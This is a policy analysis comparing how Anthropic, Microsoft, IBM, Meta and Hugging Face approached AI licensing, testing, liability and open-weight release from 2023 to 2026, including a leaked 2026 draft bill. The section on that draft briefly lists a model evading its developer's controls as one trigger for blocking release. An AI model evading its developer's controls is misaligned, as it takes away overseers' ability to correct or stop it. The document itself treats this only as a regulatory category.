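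The NTIA comment takes a similar position on dangerous models. Anthropic proposed a risk threshold, which researchers would first have to develop. Below it, the only requirement would be a test to confirm that the developer met existing safety standards before deploying the model. A model that exceeded the threshold and had inadequate safeguards would need a license to release, because deployment would halt, regulators would review the case, and safeguards would be decided "before allowing deployment".

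So in substance Anthropic proposed a license, at least for the most dangerous models. In practice, the requirement would have covered other models too until NIST published a pass mark that independent testers could apply. NIST could not have run this system because it sets standards and had no power to forbid sales. Congress would have had to give that power to NIST or another agency.

Anthropic's plan and Microsoft's license had many of the same conditions.

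| Condition | Microsoft's license | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what needs approval | The developer, for each highly capable model, and the data center operator | Each new model |
| Before training | Notice to the regulator | Registration of large runs (in the NTIA comment) |
| During training | Several checkpoints | Tests at regular checkpoints |
| Before release | Testing by staff and outside experts, then permission to deploy | A pass in tests, including some by third parties and government experts |
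| Who decides | A new regulator | Left open, with NIST suggested as overseer |
| After release | Monitoring by the developer | Recall or changes if the tests prove wrong |
| Data centers | A license, security standards and customer checks | Security standards for stored models |

The timing is nearly identical, and the main difference is who would have needed approval. Data centers would not have needed a license under Anthropic's plan, so a company with a poor safety record could still have trained its next model and submitted it for testing.

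Amodei's testimony also did not propose anything like the reports on large training runs that Microsoft wanted from data center operators. Anthropic's list of possibilities for the NTIA included remote or on-site monitoring and enforcement actions against developers that broke the rules, but Anthropic did not work out the details.

Anthropic's chief executive was clearer than Microsoft about withdrawing approval. When Blumenthal raised safety brakes, Amodei said an unsafe model would probably pass the tests at least once, so the government needed a way to recall models or have them changed. A recall removes one model from the market without affecting the company's other models. Since a recall cannot retrieve published weights, a regulator would have another reason to be stricter with open releases before they happen.

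### A new agency, and who runs the tests

Blumenthal opened the hearing by proposing a licensing regime for companies that develop high-risk AI. Bengio called for licenses, and the third witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, no senator asked Amodei for his opinion of licensing and he did not offer one. He was "very agnostic" about creating a new agency. He said Congress could create one or extend the powers of existing agencies, but had to act fast. Russell and Bengio told the senators that a new agency was necessary.

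Blumenthal also asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since one company had reportedly used graduate students while Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. But he cared more that the tests could change as people learned more, just as aircraft rules had to change when engineers found out what made planes crash.

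Anthropic took this idea much further in its NTIA comment. It advised policymakers not to define fixed standards in the near term and to treat testing as joint research between auditors and AI companies "rather than a compliance exercise". This was realistic, because auditors still relied heavily on the companies' staff to find out what a model could do. But it fits badly with a test that models must pass before they can be sold, because a company that helped to design the test could make it easier. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested staff exchanges between companies and auditors. Those might spread expertise, but they would also create the revolving door that Blumenthal and Hawley later tried to limit.

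TIME reported that in 2023 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, was urging governments to take over much of the decision-making power over AI. By January 2024 he was more cautious. He told Axios (2024) that Washington sometimes moved too fast by designing "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" when it was starting from almost nothing, and he recommended uniform testing like that in other industries. In June 2024 the software developer Simon Willison quoted Clark's warning that governments rarely give up powers they have gained, and that people should be "extremely cautious" about granting them more. Anyone who believes this would prefer a limited test to a broad licensing power.

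### Anthropic's position in 2026

The policies Anthropic later requested would give the government less power over model releases. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that Amodei and Clark went to Washington in September 2025 to press for export controls and national transparency rules. Neither policy would let the government stop a release in the United States.

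Critics still described Anthropic as a champion of licensing. In March 2026 David Sacks, the co-chair of a White House council of advisers on science and technology, said on a podcast that the company wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, he said companies would have to get permission from Washington to release a new model or sell GPUs abroad. For models, this fairly described what Amodei's 2023 tests could have become, but it was a poor description of the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress by the fall.

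Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said that it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. On that description, the law would not cover a model that could help somebody build a radiological weapon, although in 2023 Amodei had put radiological materials among the top priorities for testing.

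Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to petition a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

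The draft reverses the burden of proof in Amodei's 2023 plan. If evaluators found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, under Amodei's plan the model would fail its test and stay off the market until the developer had fixed it. Under the draft, the developer could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to forbid it, which is not a license by any reasonable definition.

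Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

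The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, but preferred the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

A company might reasonably want a court involved, especially after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June, because a judge who must hear both sides protects against arbitrary or political decisions. Hashim saw the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company the executive branch had targeted. But court involvement would also protect every other developer, including any whose model really was dangerous, and a court case may take too long if the risk is imminent.

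Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics a few days after the leak. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted his explanation that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. For example, it left out ideas from a recent essay by Amodei on pacing frontier AI development, which the company was still trying to turn into policy.

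## IBM: rules for uses instead of licenses for models

Under both Microsoft's and Anthropic's plans, someone would have examined a powerful model before the public could use it. IBM wanted the law to regulate what people did with AI rather than the models themselves. At the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, where Sam Altman asked for licenses, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, recommended this approach, which IBM calls "precision regulation".

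*Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023) compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build both desks and airplanes, and the law has different rules for each but doesn't regulate the wrench. Later that year, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the AI model to the airplane instead. IBM's disagreement with their companies is largely about which comparison fits a foundation model.

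### What the law would require

Montgomery's proposal had four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. The government would define which uses were high-risk, partly by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm was, so that companies would know in advance which rules they had to follow. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. For high-risk uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments, which would show how their systems performed on tests for bias and how else they might affect the public.

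Montgomery named credit, housing, employment and law enforcement as high-risk areas. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed her on whether Congress should allow some uses and forbid others. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she pointed to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which would outlaw uses that were "just simply too dangerous", and said Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses. Such a ban is stricter than a licensing requirement, because no company can get permission. But Montgomery did not name any use that the United States should ban.

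The impact assessment Montgomery proposed was weaker than Amodei's safety tests. A company would have to attest that it had done the assessment, but its system would not have to reach a minimum result or be approved by an official. The company could keep using a system that did badly in the assessment unless doing so broke another law.

### One model, two uses

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit. In 2023 the same language model could be used for both. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a travel website, which uses it to suggest restaurants, and to a bank, which uses it to screen loan applicants. The website and the bank are deployers, meaning companies that put AI to a particular use.

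| Duty | Developer | Travel website | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the training data and the model's performance | Yes | No | No |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the system's impact and test it for bias | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Keep monitoring and retesting the system | No | No | Yes |
| Appoint an AI ethics official and set up an ethics board | Yes | Yes | Yes |

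The bank might test for bias by submitting the same application twice under different names. If the model rated the application lower under a name common among Black Americans, the bank would have to report this in its assessment, and using the model might also break the existing law against discrimination in lending. The bank would have to repeat the test later, since the developer might update the model. The developer could not easily run the test itself, because it would not know what instructions the bank gave the model or what score an applicant needed, and this is a good reason to put most of the duties on the deployer.

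The bank would still depend on the developer for information about the training data. Montgomery wanted the law to require developers to disclose this information, along with technical details of how they built the model and how well it worked. IBM did this with "factsheets", which she compared to nutrition labels. But this requirement fits poorly with IBM's principle, because it is a mild rule for the technology itself and would apply even when the developer doesn't know how its customers will use the model.

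Most of the cost would fall on companies that used AI for high-risk purposes. A small credit union that screened loan applicants with AI would have to carry out an assessment, just as a national bank would. IBM later objected that licensing would hurt small companies, but rules for uses also burden small companies, in this case lenders and employers instead of developers.

### The original paper of January 2020

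IBM proposed precision regulation more than three years before the hearing. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), co-directors of the company's Policy Lab, set out the idea in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* on January 21, 2020. Brody and Carville (2020) reported on its release that day in *The next frontier in tech policy*, just before IBM's then chief executive, Ginni Rometty, led a panel on AI in Davos. Montgomery cited Hagemann and Leclerc's paper in her testimony.

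The IBM paper divided responsibility between "providers", which contributed research and tools, and "owners", which trained, controlled or operated the models in commercial use. Both would first make a rough assessment of the risk, based on the intended use, how far it was automated and how much people relied on the result. A high-risk use would require a more detailed assessment, which the company would have to document, open to audits and keep for a minimum period. A system that made important decisions about individuals would have to be able to explain those decisions.

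This division suited a bank that trained its own model to assess loans. Foundation models split the owner's role between the company that trains the model and the company that operates it. By 2023, Montgomery was speaking of developers and deployers instead. But the risk assessment in the 2020 paper starts from a model's intended use, and a foundation model has no single intended use.

IBM also asked for less regulation in its 2020 paper than in 2023, when Montgomery wanted Congress to make impact assessments compulsory for high-risk uses. In the paper, IBM said that companies could test for bias "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by following agreed standards, and that companies that certified their compliance might receive some protection from liability.

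IBM hoped that moderate rules would prevent strict ones. Chris Padilla, then its head of government affairs, told Brody and Carville that if the industry refused all regulation or just waited, governments would be more likely to react to some future event with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". Padilla also thought that following standards could become a selling point and might lower companies' legal liability.

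### From "potentially, yes" to no licenses

At the May hearing, Montgomery opposed regulating the technology but did not rule out licenses. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce tools such as ChatGPT, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes". She began to explain that Congress first had to define the risks, but Graham moved on.

Her answers about a new agency also varied. She told Graham she did not think the country needed one. Later Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency to monitor AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should work on designing one, she answered more carefully that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and to understand new risks.

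A week later Montgomery rejected the idea outright in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill. She argued that a new agency would take years to create, would struggle for money and staff as existing regulators do, and would add to the overlaps between them. She also argued that it would know nothing about the industries that used AI, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration understands railroads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration knows how to regulate cars, so she thought it should regulate self-driving ones too.

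Instead, Montgomery wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". Existing regulators would use their current powers, hire AI experts and work with businesses and universities. A government "Center of Competence" would advise them but not regulate anyone. Congress would also pass a law to protect people's data and make companies explain how AI had influenced important decisions about individuals.

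Montgomery's argument about expertise works well for railroads and loans, and Microsoft also wanted existing agencies to oversee such applications. It works less well for frontier models, because no existing agency was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Existing agencies were also short of staff. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said at the hearing that they lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

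In August, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in New Delhi that governments should regulate bad uses of AI and not pause the whole technology, according to Lokmat Times' *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech* (2023). He went further in a statement from around September 13, when he attended Chuck Schumer's closed forum in the Senate. techitcom's *AI and You* quoted the statement in a roundup of technology companies' views on regulation, and newspapers later reprinted it, for example the Inquirer under the title *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*.

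Krishna's three "core tenets" in this statement were that the government should regulate risky uses of AI and not algorithms, hold the creators and deployers of AI accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He wrote that licensing would be "a serious blow to open innovation" and could lead to "a form of regulatory capture". He argued that it would raise costs, disadvantage small companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players".

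In four months, IBM had gone from accepting that some AI tools might need a license to opposing licensing altogether. Part of the change may only have been that Krishna could explain his position fully, while Montgomery was answering an impatient senator. Licensing had also become a more serious prospect by September. Microsoft had published its blueprint, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had just put licensing into their outline for a law.

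Krishna's criticism applies best to a license that every developer would need. Altman and Microsoft wanted to require licenses only for the most capable models, and Krishna did not discuss how such a threshold would change the effect on small companies. His point about open-source developers was stronger, since Microsoft's conditions would have nearly banned the open release of models above the threshold. That December, IBM and Meta backed open-source developers through the AI Alliance.

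### Liability in place of a license

Krishna's second tenet might have made up for the lack of a license, because developers could release models without permission but would be liable for the harm they caused. He gave the example of a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud. He also said that a company using AI to hire people should not be able to escape a discrimination charge. He warned Congress not to repeat Section 230, which he called "a cautionary tale".

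The details IBM had given senators in June were much more modest. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) wrote that AI did not need a new liability framework because courts could mostly settle the questions under existing common law. She also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same subjects. Agencies would enforce the new rules, and individuals could not sue under them.

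This last point conflicts with Montgomery's testimony at the hearing. Hawley had suggested giving anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue. When Blumenthal told her that the duty of care she had proposed fitted this idea, she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later she wrote that IBM preferred enforcement by agencies.

An applicant denied a loan because of race could still sue the bank under existing law, but if the bank had merely skipped its impact assessment, only an agency could act. It is less clear what the applicant could claim from the model's developer. Krishna wanted the law to hold creators and deployers accountable "in the context in which they develop or deploy" AI, but he did not explain when a developer would be responsible for how a customer used a general-purpose model.

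The answer also matters for his third tenet. If developers were liable for everything that strangers did with a published model, few companies would publish one, and liability could reduce open development as much as a license would. But the threat of lawsuits would hardly make developers more careful if they were liable for very little.

Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. Gary Marcus said at the hearing that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Hawley countered that the threat of being sued is a powerful incentive, which is true for a company as large as IBM or Microsoft but less so for a start-up with few assets.

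Krishna told POLITICO in October 2023 (*IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*) that his position probably did not make him very popular. He accepted that IBM would face some legal risk under the rules he supported, but said the risk was limited, in part because IBM mainly built AI models for other companies.

### Uses that nobody has listed

The strongest objection to IBM's plan is that regulators can't set rules for dangerous uses they don't know about. Jason Matheny warned at a House hearing on June 22, 2023, that they might not know the dangerous uses of large foundation models. According to the House record, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, had asked him to compare rules for particular uses, such as standards for self-driving cars, with broad restrictions on AI development or deployment. Matheny preferred testing the models themselves, and suggested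 that the government could require this through its contracts with the companies that supply computing power.

Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, had made a related objection to Montgomery in May. She said the same AI tool could write a joke or produce something like election fraud, and she did not see how rules for uses would distinguish between the two.

Even the restaurant chatbot could pose a serious risk. The travel website that runs it has put the model to a low-risk use, so its main duty is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Suppose that the model can also give detailed answers about biology, and a customer gets it to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Amodei described this danger to the Senate, but no company has deployed the model for a high-risk purpose, and the customer would not write an impact assessment. If the developer has published the weights,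 the customer could run the model without the website.

IBM's Montgomery told the Senate that rules for applications would continue to work when the technology changed in unforeseen ways, because they applied regardless of the underlying model. She thought that regulating AI "in a vacuum", apart from its uses, would be a serious error. *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, which she wrote with Rossi and New, gave the same advice about foundation models, recommending that policymakers base the rules on risk and focus on deployers. In written answers in June, Montgomery also proposed a way to find gaps in the system, where AI might harm consumers but no existing agency could deal with it.

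This is a reasonable reply for harms that show up gradually. If debt collectors started using chatbots that threatened people, regulators would receive complaints and could add debt collection to the list of high-risk uses. But if a model can help someone start an epidemic, regulators need to know before the first complaint. The closest thing to a safety test in IBM's proposal was the developer's duty to disclose how the model performed, which would help only if the developer had looked for dangerous abilities.

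The European Union's AI Act also suggests that rules for uses are not enough. Montgomery told Coons that the Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation, and the 2021 draft did sort AI systems mainly by use. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The final 2024 law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a license.

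### Whether chips are a good precedent

Krishna said there was "a successful precedent" for precision regulation. The United States had "never licensed the invention of new chips", he wrote, and instead regulated when, where and how people used them.

He was right that a company such as Nvidia can design a faster chip without asking the government. The comparison is a fair argument against requiring a license to train an AI model, but a much weaker one against requiring a license to release it. Most of the 2023 proposals, including Smith's and Amodei's, focused on release.

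Governments also regulate chips themselves, as well as how people use them. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a government license to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule identifies these chips by their technical performance, so a company needs a license whether the Chinese buyer is a hospital or a military laboratory. Microsoft wanted a similar capability threshold for AI models. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, a month after Krishna's statement. Krishna later asked President Trump at a White House meeting to loosen export rules, including those on systems that contain regulated chips, according to New Kerala's *IBM CEO Warns Trump*.

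Chips are also easier to control than models once invented, because a factory has to make each chip and a seller has to ship it, which gives the government several chances to intervene. It has no such chances after a model's weights are published, so a government that wanted the same control over where a model went would need to require something like a license before release.

### IBM's position in 2025 and 2026

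In *IBM CEO: DeepSeek proved us right*, Krishna (February 2025) welcomed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had published the weights of a model comparable to leading American ones. He wrote that many people had assumed such a model had to be proprietary and would cost more than $1 billion to train. Krishna was defending smaller and more open models, but cheap training also weakens any licensing rule that applies only above a compute threshold. In April 2025, IBM was still repeating its three tenets, including its opposition to licensing (Daily Tribune, 2025).

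By October 2025 Krishna was asking for fewer new rules than Montgomery had. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he said he wanted federal legislation and was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to stop states from regulating AI had failed. But when Axios asked what the federal government should require, he pointed to existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer finance, and said they could stop deliberate misuse. The published interview does not mention impact assessments. IBM had not dropped oversight altogether, since on its *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page, which dates from about 2024, it supports regular audits of algorithms and public reports on their effects.

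Krishna discussed regulating uses again in an interview on May 5, 2026. According to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said banking regulators had not treated AI as a different technology and were always going to regulate its uses, such as payments and customer service. PYMNTS reported his warning that too much regulation would stifle innovation and too little would leave the risks unchecked.

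A month later, Krishna supported the voluntary reviews in Trump's executive order of June 2, a policy aimed at models rather than their uses. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) applauded the order, mainly for its attention to cybersecurity and open-source software. In an Axios interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he called for "light guardrails" that would let the government intervene when it had some evidence that "something may be too dangerous".

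This is still far from a license, because officials would need evidence before they acted. But it goes beyond IBM's 2023 position that the law should regulate only the uses of AI. The government would have to test the model to get evidence of the dangers Matheny had in mind.

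## Meta and Hugging Face: why firms that publish models objected

Krishna warned that licensing would disadvantage open-source developers. Meta was the most prominent American company publishing the weights of large language models in 2023, and had released Llama 2 two months before his statement. People could download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, where users had already shared more than 200,000 open models. Both companies accepted some regulation, and neither attacked licensing by name in its written testimony to Congress. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly accused rival companies of seeking rules that would benefit them.

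### What a publisher cannot do after release

A license can impose duties both before and after a model's release. The duties before release are no harder for Meta than for OpenAI, since either company can tell a regulator about a training run, guard the weights and let outside experts test the model. The duties after release are harder for Meta, because it cannot see what people do with the copies they download, while OpenAI keeps its weights.

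| Duty | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible, but testers must also consider what other people could do by retraining the model |
| Check who uses the model | The developer can check every account | The developer can at most check the first people to download it |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can monitor and filter requests | Impossible for copies on other people's computers |
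| Repair a fault | The developer updates the model for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, and users decide whether to switch |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can take down its own download page, but the copies remain |

A developer that published its weights could therefore promise the monitoring and user checks that Microsoft proposed, but could not keep the promise.

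Hugging Face did not dispute this. In early 2024 the NTIA asked for evidence on open models, and Hugging Face (2024) replied that a company serving a model from its own machines can monitor use, limit the number of requests and block people who break its terms. It called a locally run model "less monitorable". But it added that users can easily get around a block, and that a company may not want to delete a hosted model after building it into a popular product. The table therefore shows what a developer can do, which may be more than it actually does.

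Developers can also release a model partially, for example by making people apply for access to the weights, which Hugging Face calls gating. Meta did this with the first LLaMA model in 2023, but a single leak made the weights public. Hugging Face can add a warning to a model's page, gate the model or remove it. It limited the use of GPT-4chan, for example, because the model's training had made it unusually likely to write harassing text. Such limits make a model harder to find, but people who already have the weights can still share them directly.

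A regulator applying Microsoft's conditions would have had to decide how to treat open models above the threshold. It could have refused to license them, waived the duties that a publisher cannot meet, or allowed publication only if a model stayed harmless after hostile retraining, which is roughly where Amodei's proposed tests led. A waiver would have let any developer that disliked monitoring escape it by publishing its model's weights, and would have favored the releases that are hardest to correct.

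Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, might have had to check that a model above the threshold had a license before letting anyone download it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told a House committee in June 2023 that users had added 5,000 models in the previous week. Very few of them can have been near GPT-4 in size, so the check would have been manageable under a high threshold but unworkable if every model had needed a license.

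### What Meta told Congress

Meta had reason to be careful in Washington. In June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak and how people might misuse the model, as VentureBeat noted in its report on Delangue's testimony. The two senators proposed licensing that September.

Zuckerberg attended Chuck Schumer's closed forum on September 13. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. He said the government was "ultimately responsible" for balancing them, but didn't mention licensing.

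Zuckerberg spent most of his remarks defending open release. He wanted American companies to set the world's technical standard, and warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He said Meta could make its models safer by choosing the training data, having experts attack the models and training them to behave well. He also argued that open-source software is generally more secure because more people look for its faults, and that open models give individuals and businesses access to tools they could not build.

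He qualified this by saying that Meta was "not zealots" about openness. It did not open source everything, and he thought closed models were good too. If AI systems ever came close to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond people's, Meta would "reconsider this approach".

Zuckerberg accepted, as Microsoft and Anthropic did, that a model could become too dangerous to publish. He differed from them on how close that point was and, more importantly, on who would decide when it had been reached. Under his approach, Meta would make that decision, whereas a license would have given it to a regulator, which might have stopped publication earlier.

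LeCun presented Meta's case to the Senate Intelligence Committee six days later. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that his work at Meta did not involve developing policies, but his argument closely followed Zuckerberg's. He noted that the internet's infrastructure runs on open-source software such as Linux, and argued that an open model could similarly become a standard on which an industry built its products, instead of dozens of companies each training their own. He added that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced".

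LeCun also said that by publishing current tools, the United States could improve its models faster than potential adversaries could obtain and build on them. This is plausible for the skills American researchers gain by working on one another's models, but much less so for the models themselves, because a laboratory in Beijing can download published weights the same day as a start-up in Boston.

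LeCun was more positive about regulation than his later interviews suggest. He saw an "urgent need" for governments to agree on common standards where existing rules had gaps, and he offered to work with regulators on transparency requirements, standards for red teaming and ways to reduce risks. He hoped that American frameworks would offer an alternative to approaches "designed to curtail American innovation". He did not say which approaches he meant, and his written testimony did not mention licenses or the senators' outline.

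He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies had made at the White House in July, calling them a model for other governments. Those commitments put few constraints on Meta. The testing promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so they did not cover Llama 2, which Meta had published three days earlier. The promise to protect weights covered only unreleased ones, so Meta could still publish its models' weights.

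In its 2024 response to the NTIA, Meta asked for bipartisan federal legislation that would draw on the voluntary commitments, the work of federal agencies and expert advice, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024). Meta wanted common standards to avoid a "fragmented regulatory environment". A law based on the commitments could have made safety testing compulsory, but the commitments gave no official the power to reject a model that had been tested.

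### What LeCun said outside the hearing

LeCun was much blunter when he was not testifying for Meta. He spoke to the Financial Times in October 2023, before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he said regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive and could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety. He thought leading companies had a "superiority complex" because they claimed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, and he called this attitude "incredibly arrogant".

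O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that LeCun also accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on social media that fall of "massive corporate lobbying" to get rules that favored their own models. He worried that scientists who warned of AI catastrophes were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open-source research. He argued that AI systems would one day hold all human knowledge and culture, and had to be open so that everyone could contribute.

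These statements combine a claim about motives with a claim about danger. The claim about danger was more useful to Congress, because the companies' motives did not affect how safe their models were. LeCun told the Financial Times that it was "preposterous" to think today's AI might wipe out humanity, since the models lacked true reasoning, planning and an understanding of the world. If he was right, a license would have imposed costs for very little safety, even if every company that asked for one was sincere. Models have become far better at reasoning since 2023, which weakens his case against licensing but is not evidence of what his rivals wanted.

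His objection to regulating research also does not fully apply to the main proposals. Brad Smith of Microsoft said the license should mostly be a license to deploy, so a laboratory could have trained and studied a model without permission. But for researchers who work in the open, publishing is part of the research, so a license to release would have restricted their research but not that of a company that kept its results private.

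LeCun was speaking for himself when he accused others of seeking regulatory capture. The accusation does not appear in his testimony or in Zuckerberg's remarks, so it is weak evidence of what Meta as a company thought of licensing. LeCun was not neutral either, since he worked for Meta and the rules might have ended its strategy for releasing models.

### The AI Alliance and the charge against Microsoft

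Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance on December 5, 2023. According to O'Brien, the first members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, some universities and several AI start-ups. Darío Gil, IBM's research director, said they believed the future of AI would depend on open innovation and the open exchange of scientific ideas. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum.

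IBM's Chris Padilla said companies were trying to raise fears about open-source innovation. He called this "a classic regulatory capture approach" and said it had been "the Microsoft model for decades". He said Microsoft had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office and was now doing the same with AI.

Padilla was right that Microsoft had once fought open-source software, and the license conditions it proposed would have made open release nearly impossible above the threshold. But the licensing part of Microsoft's blueprint did not mention open source. Microsoft was also Meta's preferred partner for the release of Llama 2 and offered the model to its cloud customers. It seems more likely that Microsoft gave little thought to open models above the threshold than that it was campaigning against them.

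The division between an open camp and a closed one did not last long. Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face's documents from 2023 are milder than the firm opposition to licensing that accounts of the debate can suggest. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), which Delangue submitted to the House science committee for its June 22 hearing, doesn't mention government licenses. The only licenses it discusses are Responsible AI Licenses, which are contracts between a developer and its users that forbid certain uses of a model and don't require the government's permission.

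Delangue mainly wanted better documentation. Hugging Face encourages developers to write model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's performance, limitations and intended uses. Its website already had more than 250,000. Delangue argued that writing down a model's serious risks would discourage its developers from going further in an unsafe direction, and would leave a record for others to review. He also asked for more money for NIST to improve how it measured risks, and for public computing resources for researchers.

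He cited a Stanford University study of how well developers met the requirements of the EU's draft AI Act. BigScience, an open research project that Hugging Face had coordinated, was the only developer to score above 75 percent, while Anthropic and some others scored below 25 percent. The study largely measured disclosure, and open projects naturally disclose a lot. It is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a duty to monitor their users.

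At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation. Delangue answered that rules should focus on the sectors and uses with the greatest risks. He compared AI to software, saying it was important "to regulate the final use cases" rather than software in general, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This was close to IBM's position. But Delangue did not answer when Zoe Lofgren invited any of the witnesses to compare licensing with registration; only Rumman Chowdhury did.

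Hugging Face had given the NTIA a more detailed answer that month, which is hard to reconcile with regulating only final uses. It warned that holding only the companies that deploy a model accountable would leave some duties with companies unable to fulfill them. A bank that screens loan applicants, for example, can test a model for bias but cannot change the data someone else used to train it. Hugging Face therefore wanted to divide responsibility among those who collect the data, those who train the model and those who deploy it.

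The company even supported a restriction on releases, writing that if nobody had evaluated a model for its performance and risks, "it should not be commercially deployed". This resembles Amodei's compulsory tests, but the model would not have to reach a particular score. The word "commercially" would also seem to exempt a university that publishes an untested model for research.

Two passages of the same comment could be used to argue against licensing. Hugging Face warned against rules that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping AI. It also asked the government to give particular attention to the cost of lawyers and certification, which large companies can afford much more easily than universities, nonprofits and small businesses. However, to address these costs, the company proposed finding "the right threshold for requiring a formal certification" rather than dropping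 certification. The certificate would have been a license if a law had forbidden uncertified models above that threshold.

In September 2023 Hugging Face told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that requirements should be proportional to a system's sector, risk and popularity. It also contributed to a joint paper with GitHub on the EU's AI Act. The testimony, the NTIA comment and the evidence to the Lords show only that Hugging Face preferred rules requiring documentation to rules requiring permission, worried about the costs of compliance and wanted many rules to depend on how a system is used. In these three statements, it did not reject a government license for the most capable models.

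By March 2024 Hugging Face was more openly skeptical of the methods that licensing would need. Biden's executive order had set a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, but the company told the NTIA that no single measure, such as training compute, would reliably show what a model could do. It recommended starting with voluntary reports on which evaluations a developer had run, followed by compulsory rules in levels that depended on how people used and deployed the model. It thought that services with very many users or very large cloud computing resources deserved extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits.

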